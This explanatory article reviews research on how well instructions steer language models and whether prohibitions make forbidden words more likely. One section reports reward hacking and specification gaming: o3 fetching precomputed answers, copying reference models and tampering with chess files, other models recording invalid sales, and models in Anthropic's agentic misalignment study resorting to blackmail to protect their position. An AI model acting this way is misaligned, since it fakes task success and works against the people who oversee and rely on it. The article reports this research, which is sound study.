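# How well prompts steer language models, and whether telling a model what to avoid makes it more likely

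## What an instruction does inside a model, and what counts as backfiring

A large language model is a computer system that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Developers and users control the output mostly by writing instructions in ordinary language, such as "answer briefly" or "do not mention our competitors". The prompt is the text a model receives before it answers, including any instructions. Developers can also put instructions before the conversation, usually out of the user's sight, in a part of the prompt called the system prompt.

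Researchers disagree about how much control instructions give, especially instructions that tell a model what not to say or do. These prohibitions usually have to mention what they forbid, which might make it more likely to appear. Developers can also steer a model without instructions, by altering the numbers inside it while it runs or by training it further. Comparing these options requires some knowledge of how a model turns a prompt into an answer, and a strict definition of backfiring.

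### From prompt to answer

Given a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, a language model assigns a probability to every token that could follow. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, use the example "So long and thanks for", after which a model might give "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33. The system picks one token, often by a random draw weighted by these probabilities, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the calculation again. An instruction should be judged by how it shifts the probabilities, and one bad answer is weak evidence of that because the same prompt can produce different answers.

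The model first converts each token into a list of numbers, called its embedding. It then passes these lists through a stack of layers, from about a dozen to a hundred or more, to produce the probabilities. Each layer reads the current list at every token position, computes something from it and adds the result to the list. The lists that the model computes along the way are its activations.

A layer has two main parts, attention and a feed-forward network. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens. In an earlier draft of the same textbook, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) describe attention at its simplest as a weighted sum, in which the tokens that best match the current position get the largest weights. In "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired", the calculation for "it" draws heavily on "chicken" and "road", the two things the pronoun could refer to. The feed-forward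 network transforms the list at each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the final list into probabilities for the next token.

Attention lets a model use all the preceding text, including the instruction, when it generates each token. If a prompt asks for a description of breakfast "without mentioning eggs", both "without" and "eggs" can affect every word of the answer. Whether this makes "eggs" less likely depends on how the model learned in training to process the two words together.

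Training sets the model's weights, the stored numbers that each layer uses to compute. In the first stage, pretraining, developers adjust the weights until the model predicts a huge body of text well. Pretraining alone does not produce a model that follows instructions. Jurafsky and Martin cite an example from early work with GPT. The prompt asked for an explanation of the moon landing for a six-year-old, and the model wrote another request, "Explain the theory of gravity to a 6 year old." This was a reasonable prediction, since a document could plausibly contain a list of such requests.

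Developers correct this in post-training. They train the model on many instructions paired with suitable responses, then on pairs of responses in which a person or another model has marked the better one. A further stage rewards the model for answers that pass a program's checks. Some of these checks test the form of the answer, such as whether it includes or omits a given keyword. A current model may therefore have been trained directly to obey prohibitions, which is one reason that results from older models, or from models without post-training, may not apply to it.

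### Instructions have no channel of their own

An instruction to a language model is more text on which the model bases its predictions, so it doesn't limit what the model can do the way a setting limits ordinary software. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide to a widely used software library for running models, shows how this works. The developer's code holds a conversation as separate messages labelled "system", "user" and "assistant". The library joins them into a single sequence of tokens, typically adding marker tokens to show where each message begins. In one example, the system message asks for a friendly chatbot that talks like a pirate, and the model answers the user's question in pirate dialect. The system message sits at the front of the sequence and makes pirate words more probable, but no rule in the software forces the model to use them.

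Markers do help, since post-training can teach a model to give more weight to whatever follows a system marker. But the markers are also tokens, and the model processes them like any others. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) represents the model's input as *E*(*s*‖*u*), where the system text *s* and the user's text *u* are joined end to end and the same embedding function *E* is applied to both. After that step, no tag distinguishes the trusted numbers from the untrusted ones. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C describes training a model to prioritize instructions as an overlay on a technology that doesn't distinguish them from other text.

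This is a feature of the standard design, but engineers could change it. *ASIDE* (2025) proposes an architecture that rotates the embeddings of data, so that a word has one set of numbers in an instruction and another in material the model should only work on. Such a design could make it easier for a model to tell an instruction from a quotation, but it would not guarantee that the model followed the instruction.

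### Three ways to change behaviour, and four things to ask of them

Prompting changes the text the model reads, which changes its activations but not its weights, so the effect ends with the conversation. Activation steering adds a steering vector, a list of numbers associated with some concept or trait, directly to the activations while the model writes. Fine-tuning trains the model further on selected examples, which changes the weights, so the effect carries over into later conversations without any instruction in the prompt.

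Asking which of these gives the most control is not enough, because control has several qualities that can vary independently. Suppose a model usually writes 400 words and a developer wants about 100.

- Direction: do the answers get shorter at all?
- Degree: do they come down to about 100 words, or only to 300?
- Reliability: does the change hold across different questions, different wordings of the instruction and long conversations?
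- Side effects: does anything else change, for example because the model drops a necessary warning to save space?

An instruction can shift a model's output in the intended direction but give poor control over the size of the shift. A steering vector might allow finer adjustment but make the answers less accurate. Two researchers who agree on all the measurements can therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same method.

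### When a prohibition fails, and when it backfires

People often say that a prohibition backfired when all they saw was the forbidden word in the answer. That observation fits several different events, and a small amount of notation separates them. Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, defines P0 as the probability that a model produces the forbidden word when no instruction mentions it, and P1 as the probability once the prohibition is in the prompt. The difference is the suppression:

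suppression = P0 − P1

A positive value means the prohibition lowered the probability. The prohibition has backfired only if the value is negative, which means it raised the probability.

Rana measured these quantities in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model with publicly available weights, using questions that call for a one-word answer. The two versions of each prompt were identical except that one included a sentence telling the model not to use the word. Rana added up the probabilities of the word's variants, with and without capitals, and counted only the complete word, so "Paris" counted and "Parisian" did not. An exact calculation is rarely practical for longer answers, but researchers can generate many answers with and without the prohibition and compare how often the forbidden output appears.

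The invented cases below show how the outcomes differ.

| Request and forbidden word | P0 | P1 | Suppression | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name a common pet; not "dog" | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.50 | The prohibition helps but often fails to prevent the word |
| Name a colour for a scarf; not "teal" | 0.02 | 0.10 | −0.08 | The prohibition backfires |
| Name a farm animal; not "cow" | 0.80 | 0.01 | 0.79 | The prohibition works, though "cow" is active inside the model |

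In the pet case, the instruction cut the rate of the forbidden word by more than half, but a user who still saw the word in four answers out of ten might well conclude that the instruction had made things worse. Nine answers out of ten comply in the scarf case, and only a comparison with the baseline shows that the instruction did harm. Someone who only counted violations would rank the scarf prohibition as the better of the two.

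The farm animal case concerns the model's internal state, which the probabilities in the table don't show. A concept can be active inside the model without appearing in the answer, so evidence that a prohibition activates a concept leaves open whether the output becomes more likely. Some activation is to be expected, since a model told to avoid a word presumably needs to represent that word. Rana found that, at the moment of answering, the model attended more to the forbidden word than to the words "Do not" in 90% of the prompts where it broke the rule, but also in 93% of those where it complied. Rana also converted the activations at each layer into word probabilities. Where the model complied, the forbidden word's probability rose until around layer 25 of 28 and then fell.

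The baseline probability, P0, also limits what an experiment can find, because suppression must lie between P0 − 1 and P0. If a word has a baseline probability of 0.95, a prohibition can raise it by at most 0.05, so the prohibition can fail badly but cannot backfire by much. A rare word's probability can rise a lot but can barely fall. An average over many prompts therefore depends on how many common and rare words the researcher chose, and high average suppression can hide individual prompts on which the instruction made the word more likely.

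The choice of baseline matters just as much. In *Don't Think of the White Bear*, Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025) measure "rebound" in language models by comparing how likely a forbidden word is soon after the prohibition with how likely it is after the same prohibition and a long stretch of distracting text. A rise on this measure does not show that the word is more likely than it would have been with no prohibition.

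### Where the white bear comes from

The idea that forbidding a thought strengthens it owes much to a psychology experiment. In *Paradoxical Effects of Thought Suppression* (1987), Wegner, Schneider and colleagues had 34 students sit alone with a tape recorder and speak their thoughts aloud for two five-minute periods. In one, the students were told to try not to think of a white bear and to ring a bell whenever one came to mind. In the other, they were told to try to think of a white bear. Half the students did the tasks in the opposite order.

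Students reported an average of 6.78 white bear thoughts while trying to suppress them and 19.22 while trying to have them. Suppression was incomplete, with more than one intrusion a minute, but it was far from counterproductive. However, students who had first suppressed the thought later reported about 22 when they were free to think of it, compared with about 16 among students who began with that period. Psychologists call this later increase the rebound effect.

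Wegner later explained such findings by two mental processes, an effortful search for something else to think about and an automatic check for the unwanted thought. When a person is busy or under stress, the search weakens, but the check continues and keeps the thought easily accessible. Wang, Hagger and Chatzisarantis (2020) tested this account in *Ironic Effects of Thought Suppression* by pooling 31 studies. They expressed the results in standard deviations, where a positive number means that people suppressing a thought had it more often than people concentrating on it.

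During suppression the difference was −1.38 when participants had no other demands on them and +0.34 when they had a second burden, such as memorising a string of digits. The rebound after suppression was small, at +0.19, and did not clearly depend on the burden, although only three of the rebound results came from studies that imposed one. When Wang and colleagues corrected for the tendency of small studies to report large effects, the rebound was no longer distinguishable from zero. They caution that the correction is unreliable when results vary as much as these do.

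Even the +0.34 is not strictly a backfire. The comparison group was trying to think of the target, which is also harder under mental load, so part of the gap may come from that group thinking of it less often. The human evidence is much weaker than the popularity of the white bear suggests. Niczyporuk (2025), in *The effectiveness and adaptiveness of suppressing unwanted thoughts*, reviews the wider literature and concludes that paradoxical effects "have not been convincingly demonstrated". In a rival procedure, participants learn pairs of words, then practise not thinking of the second word when they see the first. They later remember those second words less well than words they learned but never practised on.

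A model might produce a forbidden word more often after a prohibition, but that would not show that the cause was the same as in people. Besides Wegner's automatic check, psychologists have proposed that people resist being told what to think, or that they take each intrusion as a sign that they must want the thought. A rise from P0 to P1 is not evidence for any of these explanations. It could come from attention carrying a recently mentioned word forward, from training text in which mentioning something usually leads to more talk of it, or from a failure to process "not". The timing also differs, because the human rebound comes after people stop trying to suppress the thought, whereas a prohibition in a prompt normally stays in the model's input for the whole answer.

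## The view that instructions give coarse and unreliable control

Some researchers argue that prompts control language models poorly, although nobody disputes that instructions change the output. *DIAL* (2026), which proposes a way to adjust the strength of an instruction from inside the model, reports a test of six small models on 541 prompts with requirements that a program can check, such as a required format. Google's Gemma-2-9B satisfied 9.6% of the prompts without the instructions and 72.8% with them. The other five models started between 8% and 10% and reached between 53% and 83%.

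On this view, an instruction has to compete with strong tendencies the model learned in training. Ordinary language also can't reliably specify how much of something the user wants. A request to change one thing often changes others, and an instruction can become less effective as a conversation goes on.

The same instruction can plausibly work well against a weak habit and look useless against a strong one. Suppose a hypothetical instruction divides the odds of an unwanted behaviour by ten. If the baseline probability is 0.50, it falls to about 0.09, and the instruction looks like a success. If the baseline is 0.99, it falls only to about 0.91, and a user would hardly notice. Real instructions need not follow this rule.

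### Instructions against trained habits

The best-known evidence for this view concerns reward hacking, getting a high score by exploiting how a task is scored instead of doing the task. In June 2025, *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, by METR, a nonprofit that tests the abilities of AI models, described OpenAI's o3 doing this on programming tasks. In one case, METR asked o3 for a fast program, and o3 wrote code that searched the computer's memory for the correct answer the scoring system had already calculated and returned it.

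METR then tried to stop the behaviour with instructions. It used a task in which the model must make a training script run faster while still producing almost the same trained model. The obvious way to cheat is to copy the finished reference model and skip the training. METR tried four additions to the prompt, ran o3 20 times with each, and counted how often its first response described a plan to cheat. Telling o3 to use the intended method, not to cheat, or not to reward hack had a "nearly negligible" effect, and o3 still planned to cheat in most runs. When the prompt presented the work as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, o3 planned to cheat in 14 of 20 runs.

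Twenty runs are too few to detect a modest effect. A count of 14 in 20 is compatible with a true rate from about 48% to 85%, so an instruction could have lowered the rate by ten percentage points without the test showing it. But the results do make it unlikely that any of these sentences came close to solving the problem.

Misunderstanding is not a good explanation either. On another task, METR showed o3 its own plan to cheat and asked ten times whether the plan followed the user's intention, and o3 answered "no" every time. METR suspects that the cheating comes from reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for high-scoring answers, because cheating is often an effective way to score highly. It also thinks that its tests resemble that stage more closely than the stage in which models learn to follow instructions.

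A later replication at first gave the same result. o3 cheated in all ten runs with the original prompt, and it kept cheating after the experimenter added a sentence saying it could not just copy the reference model. Rewriting the whole prompt more clearly did not help. The experimenter then warned that any attempt at cheating would lead to disqualification, and o3 cheated in only three of ten runs. That drop is unlikely to be chance, although the warning was one of several wordings tried. When the experimenter rephrased the task as a casual request from a colleague, o3 went back to cheating.

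In other tests, o3's response to instructions seems even less predictable. In a simplified version of the same task, where the model only had to write a plan and the code changes, it cheated in 98% of runs with the basic prompt. Most added instructions again made little difference, but telling it not to bypass the task by copying a reference solution worked, although a very similar sentence had failed in the replication. In a chess test, o3 faced an opponent it could not beat fairly and had access to the files that ran the game. It tried to tamper with the game in 72% of runs. Adding "Please don't cheat" reduced this to 12%, and asking it not to modify the board reduced it to 25%.

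METR's result therefore shows only that some reasonable instructions had little effect on reward hacking by one model on one task. The wider set of results is still a problem for developers, who could not have known in advance which instruction would work.

Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, tested more models in more situations. They built eight settings in which a model could score highly by doing something its users did not want. In one setting, the model cannot reach its sales quota with valid sales, but it can record invalid ones. In two coding settings, one of the tests requires a wrong answer, so a program can pass every test only by reproducing the mistake. For each setting, they wrote a prohibition that named the exploit.

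These prohibitions lowered the average rate of cheating for every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, which had little room to improve. Cheating fell almost to zero in the sales setting but only slightly in the two coding settings. The researchers warn that such instructions would probably do less in ordinary use, because a developer would not usually know the exploit beforehand.

They also tried telling the model what to do if a task was impossible. In a data-entry setting where one task file was empty, they told the model to skip anything it could not solve. The rate of invented answers fell below 3% for every model except Grok, where it was 7%. A similar option worked less well in the coding settings. Across the three settings, it greatly reduced the rates for models from OpenAI and xAI, while the rates for other models stayed about the same or rose slightly.

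The same study supports the claim that these habits come from training. Nishimura-Gasparian and his coauthors compared four pairs of models, each a model before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. In every pair, the later model cheated more, by 32% to 170% in relative terms. But the data-entry result shows that the right instruction can still override a habit that training has strengthened.

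In its 2025 study of "agentic misalignment", Anthropic put models in charge of tasks in fictional workplaces and found that some would take harmful actions, such as blackmail, to protect their position or goals. Explicit prohibitions lowered the rate of harmful acts. For later models, Anthropic reports that it reduced the rate to zero by training on a small set of conversations in which the model advises a user about an ethical dilemma. The conversations did not have to resemble the workplace scenarios, which suggests that training can change a general tendency, whereas a prohibition deals with particular acts.

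### The goblins

A less serious case can be traced all the way from a training reward to a line in a prompt. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), the company's models began to use goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The company saw a bigger increase with GPT-5.4 and started looking for the cause.

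ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and one option was "Nerdy". This personality produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, so these mentions were about 78 times as frequent in Nerdy responses as in the rest. Its system prompt asked for playful language and an appreciation of the world's strangeness, but this only partly explained the frequent mentions.

The model mentioned creatures mostly because of its training. OpenAI had used a reward to encourage the Nerdy style, and the model unintentionally learned from it to mention creatures too. In 76.2% of the datasets the company checked, this reward tended to give higher scores to answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" than to other answers to the same problems.

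The habit then spread beyond the Nerdy prompt. OpenAI applied the reward only when that prompt was present, but mentions of the creatures rose by nearly the same proportion without it during training. The company describes a feedback loop in which rewarded answers contained the creatures, the model mentioned them more often, and some of its answers became examples for further training. A search of the training examples for GPT-5.5 found many goblins and gremlins, and OpenAI also counted raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as part of the habit.

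OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and mentions of the creatures fell. It also removed the reward and filtered the creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training when the company found the cause, and it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 had, even though it never had a Nerdy personality. Employees noticed this while testing the model in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and the company added a line to the Codex prompt telling the model never to talk about goblins.

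The line was a stopgap for a model that OpenAI had already trained, and the lasting fix was a change to the training. OpenAI published no figures for Codex with and without the line, so we can't calculate how much the line suppressed what it forbids. It may have worked very well, so the case can't be counted as an example of backfire just because the line names the forbidden thing.

The case also gives some evidence against the view that instructions are weak. The Nerdy prompt was short, but its presence went with a huge increase in goblins because training had attached that habit to it. An instruction can have a large effect that its author neither wanted nor expected.

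### No reliable setting for degree

When a user writes "keep it short", the model has to infer how short. The user can add "very" or ask again, but it is hard to predict how much difference that will make.

An early attempt to measure this came from Miehling, Desmond and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models*. They put statements of principle into the system prompt, such as "It's important to do a thorough job in your work". They then asked the model whether it would say various other statements about the same trait, and repeated the test with more principles in the prompt. Plotting the change in the answers against the number of principles gives a steerability curve. The height of the curve is

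steerability = (distance from baseline to extreme − distance from steered answers to extreme) ÷ distance between the two extremes

Suppose the answers lie on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is the most conscientious. If the baseline is 0.6 and the prompt moves the answers to 0.8, the distance to the extreme falls from 0.4 to 0.2, so the steerability is 0.2. It could not have exceeded 0.4, because that was the baseline's distance from the extreme.

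With a single principle, Llama-3-8B-Instruct moved by an average of 0.22 towards the traits and 0.56 away from them, while Granite-7B moved by only 0.05 and 0.16. Adding principles usually moved a model further, but in the more capable models the effect rose quickly and then levelled off, perhaps because the later principles added no new information. In some cases, especially with Phi-3-medium, extra principles reduced the effect. Miehling and colleagues suggest that a defence against prompts containing many bad examples might explain this reduction.

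As with suppression, a model's baseline limits how far a prompt can move it, so a flat curve alone is weak evidence that the model is hard to steer. Phi-3-mini, for example, was already so close to one extreme on openness that no prompt could have pushed it much further. The models tested were also small ones from 2024, and varying the number of principles in a prompt is only a rough substitute for asking for a specific degree of a trait.

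Later studies specified the degree in the prompt, with conflicting results. *Scaling Personality Control in LLMs with Big Five Scaler Prompts* (2025) put numerical levels for personality traits into the prompt and gave the models personality questionnaires. The correlation between the requested level and the score was generally above 0.85, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. The wording mattered for some traits. With Llama-3-8B, the correlation for openness was 0.49 when the prompt described the trait only in general terms and 0.82 when it described its separate facets.

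*DIAL* used free writing instead of questionnaires. The researchers asked a model to express a concept and told it how strongly to follow that instruction, from 0 (ignore it) to 2 (follow it strongly). They found that the scale did not give fine-grained control.

The two results can both be right. A high correlation shows that scores rise steadily with the requested level, but not that the scores match that level. If a user asks for levels from 1 to 9 and gets evenly spaced scores from 4 to 6, the correlation is perfect even though the control is poor. A model may also find it easier to adjust questionnaire answers to a number in its prompt than to write a moderately Shakespearean story. Numbers in a prompt can therefore put outputs in the right order, but there is much less evidence that they can produce a chosen amount of some quality in ordinary text.

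### Changes that the user did not ask for

Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, measured the degree of change and its side effects together. They asked models to rewrite passages from news articles, social media posts, novels and plot summaries. Each prompt asked for changes to some of four attributes (reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length), using phrases such as "slightly more formal" or "much longer". The researchers used simple formulas to score each attribute from 0 to 1, so they could treat the original, the requested result and the actual result as three points in a space.

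The paper splits the model's error into two parts. Miscalibration is the error along the requested direction, divided by the size of the requested change. Side effects are the movement at right angles to that direction, divided by the total distance the text moved.

Suppose a user wants to raise reading difficulty by 0.4 and leave formality alone, but the model raises both by 0.3. Reading difficulty is 0.1 short of the target, so miscalibration is 0.1 ÷ 0.4, or 0.25. The unwanted change in formality is 0.3 and the total movement is about 0.42, so the side-effect score is 0.3 ÷ 0.42, or about 0.71.

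That invented score is close to what the researchers found. Llama-3.3-70B had the lowest median side-effect score of the models they compared, at 0.718. Larger models were better at judging how much to change. Median miscalibration fell from 0.667 for Llama-3.1-8B to 0.455 for the 70B version, but even the larger model missed by nearly half the size of the requested change. Some of this error arises because "slightly" has no exact meaning, so the researchers grouped the changes into broad ranges before scoring them.

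When users asked for a harder text without mentioning formality, the models tended to make it more formal as a side effect. Difficult texts are often more formal, and the models appear to have learned the association. They did worse on requests that went against it. Llama-3.3-70B's overall error was 0.404 on requests for changes that usually go together and 0.535 on requests for unusual combinations, such as harder but less formal.

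Better prompts reduced miscalibration, but side effects remained severe with every wording. For Llama-3.1-8B, Chang and colleagues cut miscalibration from 0.667 to 0.444 by adding specific advice and removing a sentence that told the model not to change anything else. That sentence may have made the model too cautious about making the requested changes.

Llama-3.1-8B could produce good rewrites, but the prompt did not make them common enough. When the researchers generated four rewrites with the model and kept the one closest to the request, the median error was 0.404, lower than the 0.429 that GPT-4.1 achieved with one attempt.

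In a simpler test with two attributes, reinforcement learning reduced the 8B model's average error from 0.300 to 0.119 but did not reduce side effects, whose score rose from 0.147 to 0.160. The earlier score was low partly because the untrained model had copied 13% of the texts unchanged, which produces no side effects. Still, if side effects persist after training aimed directly at the problem, they are not just a weakness of prompting.

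### Long lists and long conversations

A developer's prompt may contain dozens of requirements, and the model may have to follow them for hours. Both make instructions less reliable. *Instruction Capacity* (2026) reviews evidence that models follow instructions less well as the instructions become more numerous and as the input and answer get longer. The order of the instructions also affects how well models follow them.

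Part of the decline comes from compounding failures. A model that obeys each of ten independent instructions 95% of the time will obey all ten only about 60% of the time. But a long list can also make individual instructions less effective, which developers can sometimes reverse. According to *Instruction Capacity*, repeating the instruction at the end of the prompt often brings joint compliance back to between 90% and 100%, so in those cases the model was already able to meet the requirements.

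Researchers use the term "drift" for the gradual loss of an instruction's effect over a conversation. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) describes a 2024 study in which Li and colleagues found significant drift within eight rounds when LLaMA-2-70B talked to itself. They suggested that attention was responsible. As a conversation grows, the system prompt makes up a smaller share of the text the model reads, and later messages may outweigh it.

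Newer models still drift from their instructions over long conversations. *SEQUOR* (2026) tests whether models keep to realistic constraints, such as a required style or format, over 50 turns. Performance fell even with only one constraint, given at the start. When the researchers added or replaced constraints at random points, performance fell by an average of 27% between the first turn and the last. Even Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, which did best overall, showed significant losses.

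Language models sometimes break constraints that they can still recall, so forgetting does not explain every violation. *Models Recall What They Violate* (2026) found this in conversations of only six turns, in which a model developed ideas from a brief. The longest conversation filled 6.3% of the model's context window, so the model still had access to the brief. The researchers acknowledge that some of the violations may be adaptation to the user's latest message. Following a later request that conflicts with an earlier constraint is not always a failure.

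A third explanation is that the model returns to its trained habits. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites work by Yan and colleagues in which models gradually stopped following constraints that users had set and went back to their default way of responding. This fits the idea that an instruction only holds back a tendency that training has made stronger. But long conversations can also weaken trained behaviour. Lu and colleagues (2026) identified a direction in the activations, the "Assistant Axis", along which models move away from their trained assistant character in long conversations, especially when users are vulnerable or the talk turns to the model itself.

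*Drift No More?* (2025) found that drift tends to settle at a stable level rather than grow until the instruction has no effect. The paper models drift as a process in which each turn adds some drift while part of the existing drift fades. In the simplest version, a fraction *a* of the drift survives each turn and the new turn adds an amount *b*, so drift settles at *b* ÷ (1 − *a*). With *a* = 0.8 and *b* = 0.05, for instance, it settles at 0.25. If regular reminders cut *b* to 0.03, it settles at 0.15.

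In their experiments, reminders reduced drift. They are also easy to add, since a developer can insert them automatically without changing the model. But they may need repeating. *Instruction Capacity* notes that replacing a constraint partway through a conversation restores compliance to its original level, but compliance then declines faster than before.

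## The view that prohibitions plant what they forbid

Reminders can reduce drift, but reminding a model of a prohibition also repeats the forbidden word. Some researchers consider this a serious problem. They think a prohibition can increase what it is meant to prevent, and that a developer may do better to leave it out.

Castricato, Lile and colleagues (2024), in *Suppressing Pink Elephants with Direct Principle Feedback*, argue that mentioning a topic in a prompt makes a model more likely to bring it up, even if the prompt says not to. Their example is a chatbot for students applying to British universities that recommends Stanford, although its developer has told it not to bring up American universities. The team includes staff of Character.AI, which runs chatbots, so the worry is not limited to academics. Rana calls naming the forbidden word a risk factor, because it raised the word's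 probability in just over a quarter of the cases where Qwen broke the rule.

### How a prohibition could backfire

The argument is that a prohibition normally names what it forbids, and attention can then carry information from that name to the point where the model chooses what to write. In ordinary text, a word that has just appeared is quite likely to appear again. Only "not" or "without" makes the forbidden word less likely, and if the model gives the negation too little weight, the prohibition makes the word more likely overall.

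So the dispute is about the relative size of two effects. Suppose that mentioning a word multiplies its odds by 5. If "do not" divides the odds by 20, the prohibition divides them by 4 overall and works fairly well. If "do not" only divides them by 2, the prohibition multiplies them by 2.5 and backfires. The effects may not combine this simply in real models, but the example shows why evidence of priming alone can't settle the question.

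A developer can forbid something without naming it. Rana suggests forbidding "Paris" by referring to a word that rhymes with "ferris", but has not tested such wordings systematically. A description may also activate the concept. In *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) forbade concepts by description, for example "a large white mammal living in arctic regions". The concept was still much easier to detect in the model's activations than when the prompt left it out.

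### Early evidence that "not" is weak

Much of the early evidence concerns BERT, a 2018 Google model that fills in missing words. For "A robin is not a ___", its top two predictions were "robin" and "bird", the same two words it gave for "A robin is a ___".

*Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models* (Kassner and Schütze, 2019) found similar failures after adding negation to more than 42,000 factual statements. BERT completed both "Birds can" and "Birds cannot" with "fly", and gave the word a slightly higher probability after "cannot".

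They also tested whether mentioning a word is enough to change BERT's answer. They took questions that BERT answered correctly and put one misleading word in front of each. Given "Talk? Birds can ___", for example, BERT answered "talk". In the largest group, of 7,034 facts, a plausible wrong word made BERT miss 59.9% of the questions, while a random word made it miss 22.1%. With 20 neutral sentences between the misleading word and the question, BERT still missed 41.2%. This is good evidence that a single mention can influence a much later prediction.

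BERT could learn to handle "not", however. Kassner and Schütze trained a version of BERT on artificial sentences, and at first it handled unfamiliar negated sentences badly. After further training on sentences labelled true or false, it classified new ones perfectly. The architecture could represent negation, but training the model to fill in missing words had not taught it to do so.

Larger models did not solve the problem at first. In *Language models are not naysayers*, Truong, Baldwin and colleagues (2023) gave models prompts such as "Ibuprofen isn't a type of" and looked for completions that the negation should rule out, such as "painkiller". Among GPT-Neo models with 125 million to 6 billion weights, the larger ones made more of these errors. Errors rose sharply when the prompt first stated the positive fact, because the models tended to repeat it. But in tests of reasoning with negation,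 only the newest models with instruction training scored above chance. Nearly all models people use today have had such training.

Misreading a negated fact is also different from disobeying an instruction. In *Revealing the Unwritten*, Spinner, Kehlbeck and colleagues (2023) tested an actual prohibition. They used beam search, which generates text by keeping several of the most probable continuations at each step. When they asked a small RedPajama model which red berries grow on small green bushes, its predictions included cranberries and strawberries, but "raspberries" was not in the top three. After they told it not to use the word "raspberries", that word became its top prediction.

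That looks like a true backfire, since the comparison is with the same question without the prohibition. But the result comes from one question and one small model. The researchers also chose "raspberries" because the model had not suggested it, so the word's probability had little room to fall.

### Image generators that drew the forbidden object

The most vivid examples come from image generators. In *Do not think about pink elephant!*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2024) asked Stable Diffusion to draw an abstract idea without a concrete object, using prompts such as "draw love, without book". The forbidden object appeared in 75.54% of attempts. Suggesting a replacement, as in "include bird, instead of book", reduced this to 51.78%.

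Hwang and colleagues did not report how often the objects appeared when the prompt never mentioned them, so they did not measure backfiring directly. Still, their pairs included wisdom with a shoe and despair with a cat. Few pictures of wisdom would contain a shoe by chance, so mentioning the object probably caused most of the failures.

They trace the problem to the part of the system that converts the prompt into numbers. Its numbers for a phrase like "love not book" were closer to the sum of "love" and "book" than to "love" minus "book". They argue that attention can't remove a concept because it combines information from different words by weighted averaging.

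This argument does not carry over well to chat models. A language model transforms the information that attention brings in, and the result can lower a word's score as well as raise it. Mann and colleagues cite earlier work that found a component of GPT-2 Small that lowers scores in this way.

One of Hwang's examples shows the difference. DALL-E 3 uses a language model to rewrite the user's request before drawing. When the researchers asked for love without a white bear, the language model wrote a longer request that correctly repeated the prohibition, but the system still drew a white bear. The language model had kept the meaning of "without", so the failure came after the rewriting step.

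### ReboundBench

In November 2025, Mann and colleagues released ReboundBench, a set of 5,000 prompts for finding the white bear effect in language models. Each prompt gives a topic, a prohibition and then some distracting text. One consists of a request for a piece about farm animals, the instruction "Do not mention sheep" and a sentence about cows and pigs. The researchers measured the probability that the next word would be "sheep".

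The distracting text plays the part of the second task in experiments on people. It ran from nothing to 1,024 tokens and came in three kinds:

- Semantic: coherent text about the topic that leaves out the forbidden word.
- Syntactic: grammatical filler that means very little.
- Repetition: restatements of the surrounding text.

Mann and colleagues tested nine open models, from GPT-2 Small to two models with about 20 billion weights, GPT-NeoX-20B and GPT-OSS-20B. Their main measure was

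rebound = log₂(probability of the word now) − average log₂(probability after the longest distracting text)

The "longest" texts were the top 5% by length. The result is in bits, and each extra bit means that the probability has doubled.

By this measure, most models showed a rebound soon after the prohibition. Semantic text generally produced the strongest effect and repetition the weakest. The effect faded quickly in the smaller models and tended to last longer in mid-sized ones. However, the small Bloom-560M showed a robust rebound with every kind of text. GPT-OSS-20B was the exception, showing little rebound or even a negative one.

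A second experiment compared the probabilities that models assigned to neutral and negative statements about the same thing. Models that separated the two more sharply tended to have longer-lasting rebounds, with a correlation of about 0.44. If that correlation was calculated across the nine models, it could easily be due to chance.

The researchers also looked for the cause inside Llama-3-8B-Instruct by disabling its attention heads one at a time and measuring how the forbidden word's score changed. Heads are the units that make up attention in each layer. They work in parallel and can draw on different earlier tokens, and the model has more than 1,000 of them.

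Most heads made almost no difference, and 15 to 20 heads typically accounted for at least 80% of the rebound. Heads in the first eight layers tended to suppress the word. The strongest suppressors were in layers 8 to 13 and the strongest amplifiers in layers 12 to 17. Overall, 29.7% of the heads pushed the word's probability down and 26.7% pushed it up.

These results fit the idea of two opposing effects, but they don't show which is stronger. Mann and colleagues treat the word's probability after very long distracting text as its natural probability for the model, reasoning that the prohibition's influence has faded by then. But the influence of the topic and of the word's mention has faded too, so the model might be unlikely to write "sheep" at that point whatever the prompt had said about sheep.

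This measure can be misleading. Suppose "sheep" has a probability of 0.04 with no prohibition, 0.01 soon after the prohibition and 0.001 after a thousand tokens of other text. The measure gives a rebound of 3.3 bits, because 0.01 is ten times 0.001, even though the prohibition has cut the word's probability by three quarters, from 0.04 to 0.01.

The study's design does include the right comparison. Its matched neutral prompts leave out the prohibition and keep the same length of distracting text, and the paper defines a suppression score from them:

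suppression score = average of [log(probability in the neutral prompt) − log(probability after the prohibition)]

A negative score would mean a backfire, but the paper gives no values for this score in its text or tables. The rebound results use the long-text baseline instead, so they don't establish that any of the nine models backfired. The analysis of heads has a similar weakness, since a head that copies recent words would also make "sheep" more likely after "Write about sheep".

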